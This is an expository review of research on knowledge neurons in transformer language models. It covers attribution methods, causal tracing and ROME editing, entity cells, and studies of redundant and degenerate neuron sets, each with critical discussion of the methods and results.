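# Redundant, degenerate and cross-lingual knowledge neurons in language models

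## What a knowledge neuron is

A knowledge neuron is a hidden unit in a language model that researchers have tied to one fact, for example that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Language models can complete the sentence "The capital of Ireland is" without an outside source, so the information must be stored in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, along with a method for finding such units, and proposed that a handful of them express any given fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* that different neurons can each carry the same fact, and that some neurons carry a fact in several languages. Other researchers doubt that these neurons hold facts at all. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who wants to correct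 or delete a fact in a model needs to know how many places to change.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention first moves information between tokens. A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix of word embeddings to give every word in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

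Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_i m_i v_i + b, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $b$ is a constant. Each index $i$ refers to one neuron, which has a key vector $k_i$ and an output weight vector $v_i$ that Geva and colleagues call its value. The neuron's activation $m_i$ depends on how well $x$ matches the key, after passing through a simple function $f$ that typically turns negative numbers into zero or something close to it. When the match is good enough to make the neuron active, the value determines what the neuron adds.

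To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that most activated each neuron, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

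Each value influences which word the model predicts next. If a neuron's contribution reached the output unaltered, it would add $m_i (v_i \cdot e_w)$ to the score of each word $w$, where $e_w$ is that word's embedding. A value that points towards the embedding of "Dublin" would therefore raise the score of "Dublin" in proportion to the neuron's activation. In practice, later layers usually change the contribution before it reaches the output. Geva and colleagues nevertheless set these changes aside and compared each value's highest-scoring word with the word that followed the text that best matched the key. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. In the layers above, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, which is small but far higher than the 0.0004% expected by chance.

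They also found that a single neuron seldom determines a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. The exceptions often involved common words like "the" or very short inputs. This finding gets less attention than the idea of a neuron as a memory cell, but it matters when looking for the neurons behind a fact, because a prediction is usually the sum of many small contributions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same key-value formula.

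### Turning a fact into a query

To look for a fact's neurons, researchers first need a standard way to query a model for the fact. They write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turn it into a sentence with the object left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) probe, which is built from such queries. A model does well on LAMA if it ranks the correct word high among the words in a fixed vocabulary.

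The fill-in-the-blank format has limits that carry over into the neuron studies. A model may fail on one wording of a relation and succeed on another, so, as *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) points out, a LAMA score gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. For models that read left to right, such as GPT-2, LAMA uses only the queries whose blank falls at the end, according to *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020). Dai and colleagues used only blanks that a single word can fill.

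Work on several languages usually uses mLAMA, the multilingual extension of LAMA introduced in *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021). Experimenters can use it to query a model for the same triple in, for example, English and French, and compare which neurons matter in each language.

### Scoring the neurons

Dai and colleagues worked with BERT, a model that fills in masked words. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They examined the neurons at the position of the masked word to work out how much each one contributed to the correct answer.

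An obvious measure is the gradient: how fast the answer's probability changes when the neuron's activation moves slightly. But if the neuron has already driven the probability close to its ceiling, a slight move changes nothing, and the gradient is near zero even though the neuron did the work. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by adding up the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. Its inventors used it to divide a prediction among a network's inputs; Dai and colleagues applied it to neurons, with zero as the baseline. Write $\bar w$ for the neuron's actual activation on a given query, and $P(c)$ for the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes that activation at $c$. The attribution score is

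$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the activation climbs from nothing to its normal level, and the integral collects the change in probability on the way. No one can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a Riemann sum, which takes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

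$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) \approx \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}, \qquad m = 20$$

Twenty points is at the low end of the usual range. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites 20 to 300 as enough to come within 5% of the true value.

Taken literally, the formula moves one neuron at a time. Integrating that neuron's gradient from zero to $\bar w$ gives $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability the model loses when that neuron alone is set to zero, so a neuron with a perfect backup would score zero. In practice, the computation probably moves many neurons from zero together, as the original method does with inputs. Moving every neuron separately would take about 6.6 million gradient computations for nine wordings of one fact, too many for the 13.3 seconds per fact that Dai and colleagues report.

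Whether the method varies activations one at a time or together affects whether it can find interchangeable neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, both normally 1, and the answer's probability is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, so either neuron is enough alone. If only $a$ varies from 0 to 1, the probability stays at 1 because $b$ is still 1, and $a$ scores 0. If both rise together from 0 to 1, each equal to $\alpha$, the gradient for $a$ is $1-\alpha$, which integrates to one half, so each neuron gets half the credit. Varying all the activations together also guarantees that the scores add up to the total change in the prediction, a property that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they did not address how the parts being scored interact.

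For each query, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these would relate to grammar or to particular words in the query, so the researchers repeated the procedure over many paraphrases of the same fact and kept the neurons that passed in most of them. The paraphrases came from ParaRel, a set of expert-written templates. After dropping relations with too few templates, they had 27,738 facts across 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine templates per relation.

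The threshold for "most of them" started at 70% of the paraphrases. The researchers then adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. The sets are therefore small partly because of the chosen threshold. A lower threshold would return more neurons for the same fact, and the procedure doesn't identify a boundary between the fact's neurons and others. The paraphrase filter also removes only neurons that depend on wording, not those that depend on something all the paraphrases share, such as the word "Ireland" or the need for a city's name.

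### Turning neurons off and up

An attribution score estimates what a neuron contributes, and researchers usually check it by intervening. In suppression, they set the activations of the chosen neurons to zero while the model answers the query. In enhancement, which Dai and colleagues call amplification, they double the activations. Researchers can also change weights. Setting a neuron's output weight vector to zero removes its contribution for every input, so this can be used to erase something permanently. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) also zeroed or doubled the connection weights between neurons.

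Researchers then compare the probability of the correct answer before and after:

$$\Delta \mathrm{Prob} = \frac{\mathrm{Prob}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{Prob}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Prob}_{\text{before}}}$$

This measure is relative, so a large percentage fall does not necessarily change the model's answer. Suppose suppression lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.40 to 0.30. That is a fall of 25%, close to the 29% average that Dai and colleagues obtained, but "Dublin" may still be the model's first choice, in which case the answer would still be correct under LAMA.

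A fall in probability also means little without a comparison, because damaging a network can make many answers less likely at once. Dai and colleagues compared their neurons with a similar-sized set picked by raw activation. Chen and colleagues (2023) instead divided the average change for the target fact by the average change for a randomly chosen fact of a different type. A high ratio means the intervention affected the target fact more than the unrelated one. It gives much less information about related facts, such as the capitals of other countries, because the comparison deliberately excludes them.

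### Redundancy and degeneracy

A model may still give the right answer after an experimenter suppresses some of a fact's neurons. Biologists have long dealt with similar results, and the terms for two possible explanations come from them. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, distinguish redundancy, in which identical elements perform the same function, from degeneracy, in which structurally different elements do. Degenerate elements may produce different outputs in other contexts, so they are not simply backups for one another. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argue that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. The terms are not used consistently across the literature, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* (2022)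 lists "functional redundancy" and "distributed redundancy" among the other names for degeneracy.

Two fruit fly proteins are an example. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of certain growing nerve fibres that makes cells stick together. The Abelson protein is an enzyme inside the cell. *Genetic analysis of a drosophila neural cell adhesion molecule* (1990) reports that flies without fasciclin I survived and had no gross defects in their nervous systems. Mutants in the Abelson gene had no gross defects in the central nervous system either, but embryos with both mutations had major ones. The two proteins are very different, but the embryo apparently needs only one of them to avoid these major defects.

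The double mutant does not quite prove that the proteins do the same job. The result could look the same if each protein did a different part of the work and the embryo could survive losing either one but not both. The result also doesn't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses degeneracy to explain why combined brain lesions can do more damage than the sum of the single ones, but two identical spares would produce the same pattern. Telling degeneracy from redundancy requires looking at what else each part does.

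In a transformer, two neurons with the same key and the same value would be redundant, and deleting one while doubling the other's value would change nothing. Two neurons would be degenerate if they had different keys and both made "Dublin" more likely on the Irish query but did unrelated things elsewhere. Chen and colleagues borrowed the biological term "degenerate" for their interchangeable neurons because deleting one may leave the fact in question intact but still damage other facts.

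### Influence, need and storage

Much of the disagreement over knowledge neurons comes from conflating claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a neuron influences an answer, meaning that changing its activation changes the answer's probability. Attribution scores and suppression both test this directly, and a great many neurons will pass. For example, a neuron that raises the score of all city names influences the answer "Dublin" even though it has nothing to do with Ireland.

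The claim that the model needs the neuron is stronger, because it means the model no longer gives the correct answer without that neuron. A 25% fall in the answer's probability does not establish this if the answer still ranks first. A neuron with a working backup is not needed, however much it contributes when both are active.

A neuron stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland if its weights hold the link between Ireland, capital and Dublin. Whether the model needs the neuron to recall the fact does not settle this. A model might fail without a neuron that only registers that the query asks for a capital. And if a model held two full copies of a fact, each copy would store it, but the model would not need either one in particular. Evidence for storage therefore has to go beyond a drop in the probability of the right answer when the neuron is suppressed. It should at least show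 that the effect is specific to the fact, and preferably that rewriting the neuron's weights changes the fact the model gives, including in wordings and languages the experimenter did not use to find the neuron. Researchers have not agreed on a sufficient test.

The original papers move freely between these claims. Dai and colleagues mostly write that knowledge neurons "express" a fact or that their activation correlates with its expression, but they present the results as shedding light on how models store knowledge. Chen and colleagues (2023) go further. They define a group of neurons as degenerate if the fact's probability holds steady when any part of the group is suppressed but drops when the whole group is. They conclude that "these neurons store the same knowledge", but the definition only covers whether the neurons are needed, not whether they store the fact.

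Single-location storage is the view that a model holds a fact in one small, identifiable set of neurons or weights. This is a strong claim. It would be easy to test if removing those neurons always erased the fact and if the fact used the same neurons in every language, but the reported findings are messier. If a fact survives the loss of its neurons, or depends on different neurons in another language, it is unclear whether it still has a location.

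## The case that a fact has one small location

Researchers who believe that a fact has one location disagree about how small it is. The strong claim is that a fact is stored in one neuron or a handful of them, which an experimenter could list by layer and number. The weak claim is that it is stored in a narrow band of layers, which matter mainly while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. The weak claim doesn't require any single neuron in the band to matter much.

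### The first results, in BERT

The strong form of this claim begins with Dai and colleagues, who found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT, mostly in the topmost layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. A sizable part of each fact's set may therefore concern the relation, such as "is the capital of", rather than the specific entities, such as Dublin and Ireland.

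Dai and colleagues found that suppressing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and enhancing them raised it by 31.17%. For neurons picked by raw activation, the probability fell in both cases, by 1.47% with suppression and 1.27% with enhancement. On new text from the web, the knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 for passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked) and 0.019 for passages that mentioned the subject alone.

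They then tried to change facts by subtracting the embedding of the old answer from each neuron's output weight vector and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This was a striking result for about four neurons out of 36,864, but the comparison is weak. Many random neurons are close to inactive on any given query, so editing them barely affects the output. Equally active neurons would have been a fairer control.

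Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of the 20 neurons identified most often across each relation's facts. For places of birth, the model's perplexity, which rises as the right answers become less probable, increased by 106.6% on that relation and 1.1% on others. For work locations, it increased by 141.2% and 10.1%. The damage was therefore fairly specific to the relation, but not to a single fact.

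### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

The weak form comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which looked for the layers involved in recall, not for individual neurons. Its method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". The first run is normal, and the experimenter records every internal vector. The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one recorded vector, at one layer and one token. That vector's indirect effect is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third.

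In GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contributions at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take the subject as input and output stored properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

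Tracing shows where information passes during recall. To test whether the weights there can hold a fact, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into them with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a feed-forward layer's output weights as a matrix $W$ that turns a key (the activations of all the layer's neurons) into a value (the layer's output). The experimenter averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short contexts to get the key $k_*$, and then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is

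$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \text{so that } \hat W k_* = v_*$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. The vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the layer's old output and the desired one.

Meng and colleagues tested this on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. Similar subjects mostly kept their correct answers (75.4%, against 78.1% before editing). Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested. Dai and colleagues' editing method scored only 28.7% on the same test, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model, but they had developed it on BERT, not GPT-2.

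These results support the weak form but not the strong one. The formula adds a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ to the output weights of potentially every neuron in the layer, and Meng and colleagues distinguish their view from the idea that each neuron is a separate memory. Writing a new fact into a layer also doesn't prove that the old one was there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions the link between the locations that tracing identifies and the locations where edits work.

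Later tracing has partly confirmed the pattern. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities and again found that feed-forward layers contributed most at the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several families of models and found that early feed-forward layers dominated in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention layers had more effect. However, keeping those attention layers in their corrupted state made little difference, and the two kinds of test agreed only after Choe and colleagues blocked the layers' output completely. Tracing may therefore commonly point to a band of layers, though not always feed-forward ones.

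### Entity cells

The newest evidence for a very small location concerns entities (named people, places and other things). In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons that each correspond to one entity. They call these neurons entity cells, by analogy with the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the grandmother cell goes back to a mocking 1969 lecture in which Jerome Lettvin described a surgeon who erased a patient's memory of his mother by deleting one cell.

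Where Dai and colleagues kept the fact fixed and varied the wording, Yona and colleagues kept the entity fixed and varied what the prompt asked about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about entities, and recorded every feed-forward neuron in Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first rescaled each activation by the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

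$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Here $z$ is the rescaled activation, and the mean and standard deviation are over prompts about the same entity. A neuron that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate entity cell. Yona and colleagues used just two prompts per entity, which they admit can make individual results unstable. Two activations can be close by chance, which makes the standard deviation tiny and inflates the score.

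For 99% of entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Dai and colleagues had found their neurons in BERT's upper layers, at the position of the missing answer. Both groups speak of localising knowledge, but they studied different stages of processing. A neuron that responds to a name in an early layer is unlikely to have the same function as one that promotes an answer in a late one.

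Yona and colleagues tested the cells by multiplying each one's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, recall about Barack Obama dropped from 1.0 to 0.123 on a scale calibrated with unfamiliar names, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed, from 1.0 to 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test that required recall about the target entity to fall substantially without the model breaking down generally.

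This is a harsher intervention than ordinary suppression, because a factor of −3 makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength. Suppose an entity cell and a backup each contribute 1 unit, and recall needs 1 unit in total. The backup is enough when the cell is set to zero, but when the cell contributes −3, the total is −2 and recall fails. Yona and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the model needs the cell, but the result can't rule out a backup.

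They also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal vector at X to an average over entities. Then they activated one entity cell at that position. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On the 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, activating the correct entity's cell succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's cell.

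One neuron nearly always worked as well as several. In one count, 41 of 79 entities passed with one neuron and 42 passed when more were used. A second count covered all 131 entities whose cells had passed the first test, and required the answer to regain at least 30% of its usual probability and to beat both controls. In this count, 74 entities passed with one neuron, or 37% of the original 200. That share may be too high, because Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the cell's normal difference from the average, and they acknowledge that this may be optimistic. The entities were also popular ones, for which the method works better.

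### Other models, names and languages

Yona and colleagues ran the same procedure on six other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training to follow instructions, had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Qwen3-8B also had early candidates, but the effects of intervening on them were weaker. Outside the Qwen family, few cells passed both tests, even when Yona and colleagues activated up to five neurons at once:

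| Model | Cells that passed the first test (of 200) | Entities that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, reversing the target's cell also reduced recall about the control entity. A model therefore may or may not have a small location for an entity, and most of the evidence comes from one model.

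The tests of aliases and languages are much smaller, with one entity for each kind of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, most spellings of "Barack Obama" shared a top neuron, as did "FBI" and its full form, and "Paris" in several scripts. The "Paris" test changed only the name inside the same prompt templates, so it doesn't show what happens when the whole query is in another language. Yona and colleagues don't report whether reversing the Paris neuron damages recall in a second language. In the four models from other families, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of attempts across the three kinds of variation.

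Their full list of cells gives another reason for caution, because some pairs of entities share a cell, which therefore doesn't identify either one. Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond mostly to the last word of the name, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells.

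### Access to a fact and storage of a fact

Yona and colleagues call entity cells "access points" and suggest that these cells direct the model towards facts spread over other parts of the network. They do not claim that a cell contains everything the model knows about its entity. If they are right, disabling a cell would make the facts hard to retrieve but would not erase them.

A neuron has one output weight vector, so the Obama cell adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, whether the prompt is about his wife or his birthplace. That vector could contain both answers, with later layers selecting the relevant one. Or it could only identify the subject as Obama, with the weights of later layers supplying the facts about him. On either account, reversing the cell would damage many of those facts and activating it would restore them, so the main experiments cannot distinguish the two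 accounts. The shared cells support the second, because Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron but have different facts, so something else in the model must distinguish them.

Independent evidence also suggests that models represent whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler components, and found directions that indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity. Reversing the Obama cell might therefore work by making the model treat his name as unfamiliar, while every fact about him remains in the weights.

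A better test of storage would be to change the neuron's output weights so that one fact about Obama changed and the others stayed the same. Yona and colleagues tried to change the model's answer about his spouse while preserving six other facts, but they did this by adding a freely chosen vector to the model's internal state at his name, without changing the neuron's weights. They also tried only one case, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the neuron stores.

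Other recent work supports small sets of neurons more than single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that, in a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons carry out steps such as mapping the city to its state. Each such step serves many facts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several neurons contribute jointly to the facts of a relation and that none fully encodes a fact alone. The strong form of the claim is therefore hard to defend if it means one neuron per fact.

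### Predictions for redundancy and for a second language

If a fact is stored in only one small set of neurons, zeroing that set should remove the fact however the query is worded, and no other set should be able to supply it. Zeroing the neurons found with an English query should also damage the French answer as much as the English one, and an edit made in English should change both answers.

The weak form allows more redundancy. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well, and in their account several of these layers accumulate information about the subject. The band could then still hold a fact after losing some neurons or even a layer. They also found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with Seattle as the subject need separate edits, so even on their view a model can store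 one fact about the world twice. For a second language, the weak form predicts the same band of layers but not necessarily the same neurons. An edit made in English would carry over to French only if the subject's French name produced a similar key.

If entity cells are access points, an experimenter could find different neurons for "Ireland" and "Irlande" that both lead to a single stored fact. Zeroing the English neuron would then leave the French answer intact, but the same result would occur if the model stored two copies of the fact.

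## The case that several neuron sets can each carry a fact

When Dai and colleagues suppressed a fact's knowledge neurons, the correct answer kept about 71% of its probability on average. Their method may have found only some of the neurons that support a fact, or a model may have several sets of neurons for the same fact, any one of which is enough to recall it.

A team led by Yuheng Chen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for the second explanation in two papers. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a conference in March 2024. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a revised conference version in 2025, and each of these two versions contains experiments that the other lacks.

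### Pairs of interchangeable neurons

Chen and colleagues first find a fact's knowledge neurons with a variant of integrated gradients. Dai and colleagues used zero as every neuron's baseline. Chen and colleagues instead replace one word of the query at a time with a mask or an end-of-text marker, use the neuron's activation on the altered query as the baseline, and add up the scores over all the words. To evaluate the neurons, they divide the damage to the target fact by the damage to unrelated facts. On English queries, the neurons found with the new baseline scored 2.3% better on this ratio in a multilingual BERT and 7.6% better in mGPT, a multilingual GPT-style model.

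They explain degeneracy with a hypothetical fact that has ten knowledge neurons, numbered 1 to 10. Suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 barely changes the answer's probability, but suppressing all five causes a large drop. They infer that both sets hold the fact and that the model needs at least one of them.

To state this precisely, let $N$ be the fact's knowledge neurons, $P(X)$ the probability of the correct answer when only the neurons $X$ out of $N$ are active, and $d$ a group of neurons within $N$. The group is degenerate if it meets two conditions:

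$$P(N) - P(N \setminus s) \le T_{\text{low}} \quad \text{for every } s \subsetneq d$$

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus d) > T_{\text{high}}$$

The first condition means that suppressing any part of the group, short of the whole, lowers the probability only slightly, and the second means that suppressing the whole group lowers it substantially. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20, for example, a pair would qualify if suppressing either neuron alone lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.57 and suppressing both lowered it to 0.30.

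$T_{\text{high}}$ must be at least twice $T_{\text{low}}$ to exclude pairs of neurons whose effects simply add up, but the 2023 paper doesn't give either value. If $T_{\text{low}}$ were 0.05 and $T_{\text{high}}$ were 0.08, two neurons that each added 0.045 to the probability would qualify, because losing one would lower it by 0.045 and losing both would lower it by 0.09, even though neither would be a backup for the other.

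Checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that every degenerate group contains exactly two neurons, which reduces the work to the order of $n^2$. Thirty neurons, for example, have more than a billion subsets but only 435 pairs. The algorithm first suppresses each neuron alone and discards any whose suppression lowers the probability by more than $T_{\text{low}}$. It then suppresses the remaining neurons two at a time and keeps each pair whose suppression lowers the probability by more than $T_{\text{high}}$.

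Because of this shortcut, the experiments never tested anything like the ten-neuron example, where the interchangeable sets contain two and three neurons. They would also miss a trio in which any one neuron is enough to produce the answer, because suppressing two would leave the third active. And since the search covers only neurons with high attribution scores, it could overlook a backup that contributes little until another neuron fails.

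The team found degenerate pairs in both multilingual models, using English and Chinese queries. To test whether these pairs arose because the models had learned the same fact once in each language, they repeated the search in BERT and GPT-2, which are monolingual, and found degenerate pairs there too. Multilingual training therefore can't be the general cause, although a multilingual model might still have extra copies of a fact for its languages.

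It is harder to tell how common the pairs are. The team plotted their distribution over the layers, but did not report what share of facts have at least one pair, or how often randomly chosen pairs would meet the same conditions. The pairs occur in much the same layers as ordinary knowledge neurons. The team took this as a sign that degeneracy is closely tied to facts, but some resemblance is inevitable because the algorithm draws the pairs from those neurons.

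### The fact-checking test

Chen and colleagues next asked whether the degenerate neurons could help detect false statements. They took facts from mLAMA and created false versions by swapping in another answer to the same kind of question, such as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania. They then divided the facts for each relation into two parts and collected the degenerate neurons that recurred across many queries in the first part. For each statement in the second part, they averaged these neurons' activations and classified the statement as true if the average exceeded a threshold. As a baseline, they had the model judge the statements directly.

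They scored both methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted statements that are true) and recall (the share of true statements that the method accepts).

| Model and language | F1, model judges directly | F1, degenerate neurons | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 0.362 | 0.541 | 49% |
| mGPT, English | 0.021 | 0.433 | 1,962% |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 0.020 | 0.654 | 3,170% |
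| mGPT, Chinese | 0.0004 | 0.669 | 167,150% |
| BERT, English | 0.460 | 0.535 | 16% |
| GPT-2, English | 0.021 | 0.415 | 1,876% |

The gain of 167,150% is so large because the baseline F1 score was only 0.0004. The resulting score, 0.669, is only slightly higher than the 0.654 that multilingual BERT reached in Chinese with a gain of 3,170%. The improvement was modest where the baseline was reasonable, as with English BERT.

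The baselines are also strange. In Chinese, the mGPT baseline had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.0002. A method that accepts every true statement can't have a precision below the proportion of true statements in the test, so at most 0.02% of the statements could have been true. This is hard to reconcile with a test built by giving each fact a wrong answer. If half the statements were true, accepting every statement would give a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the F1 for the degenerate neurons in five of the six settings.

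Even a clear success would provide little evidence about whether neurons are interchangeable. The team deliberately used neurons from other facts with the same relation, so that the neurons for the fact under test could not reveal the answer. The test can therefore show that some neurons are more active when a capital city is correct than when it is wrong, but not that two neurons each carry the fact about Tanzania.

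The test also lacked a comparison with ordinary knowledge neurons until Chen and colleagues added one in the 2024 preprint. In GPT-2, ordinary knowledge neurons had an F1 of 0.500 and degenerate ones 0.508. In Llama 2 7B, a larger model from Meta, the scores were 0.468 and 0.502. The differences were larger when the team used the true answer to locate the neurons for each tested query. Ordinary neurons then scored 0.618 and degenerate ones 0.667 in GPT-2, compared with 0.643 and 0.682 in Llama 2. In GPT-2, the degenerate neurons scored higher only because they accepted more true statements, as their precision was lower (0.549 against 0.600). Most of the ability to detect false statements in this setup therefore comes from knowledge neurons in general rather than from degeneracy. The 2025 version leaves the test out.

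### From pairs to components

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* identifies two faults in the team's earlier method, which limited each group to two neurons and ignored how the neurons connect. It divides a fact's knowledge neurons into base degenerate components, each of which can contain any number of neurons. Neurons within a component work together, and the components are interchangeable. In the 2023 paper, by contrast, the two neurons in a pair were each other's backups.

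Chen and colleagues define the fact's degenerate knowledge neurons as a collection of components $D = \{B_1, \dots, B_s\}$ for which

$$P(D) \approx P(B_i) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\varnothing) \ll P(B_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Any one component alone gives the answer about the same probability as all of them together, but suppressing them all leaves the model unable to answer.

To find candidates, the team assumed that neurons with strong connections tend to hold knowledge together. It defined the distance between neurons $A$ and $B$ in adjacent layers as the inverse of the weight connecting them:

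$$d_{AB} = \left| \frac{1}{w_{AB}} \right|$$

A weight of 0.5 gives a distance of 2, and a weight of 0.1 gives a distance of 10. For neurons further apart, the distance is the length of the shortest path through the fact's other knowledge neurons. Neurons in the same layer are infinitely far apart, because information doesn't pass directly between them, but they can join the same cluster through a neuron in another layer.

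The meaning of $w_{AB}$ in a transformer is unclear because no single weight connects a neuron in one feed-forward layer to a neuron in the next. The first neuron's output reaches the second only through the token's vector, which attention may change on the way. A natural substitute would be the dot product of the first neuron's output weight vector and the second neuron's key, but the team doesn't specify how it calculated the weight. The team acknowledges that the distance ignores the weight's sign, so two neurons count as close whether one strongly inhibits or strongly activates the other. The distance also ignores any path through neurons outside the fact's set.

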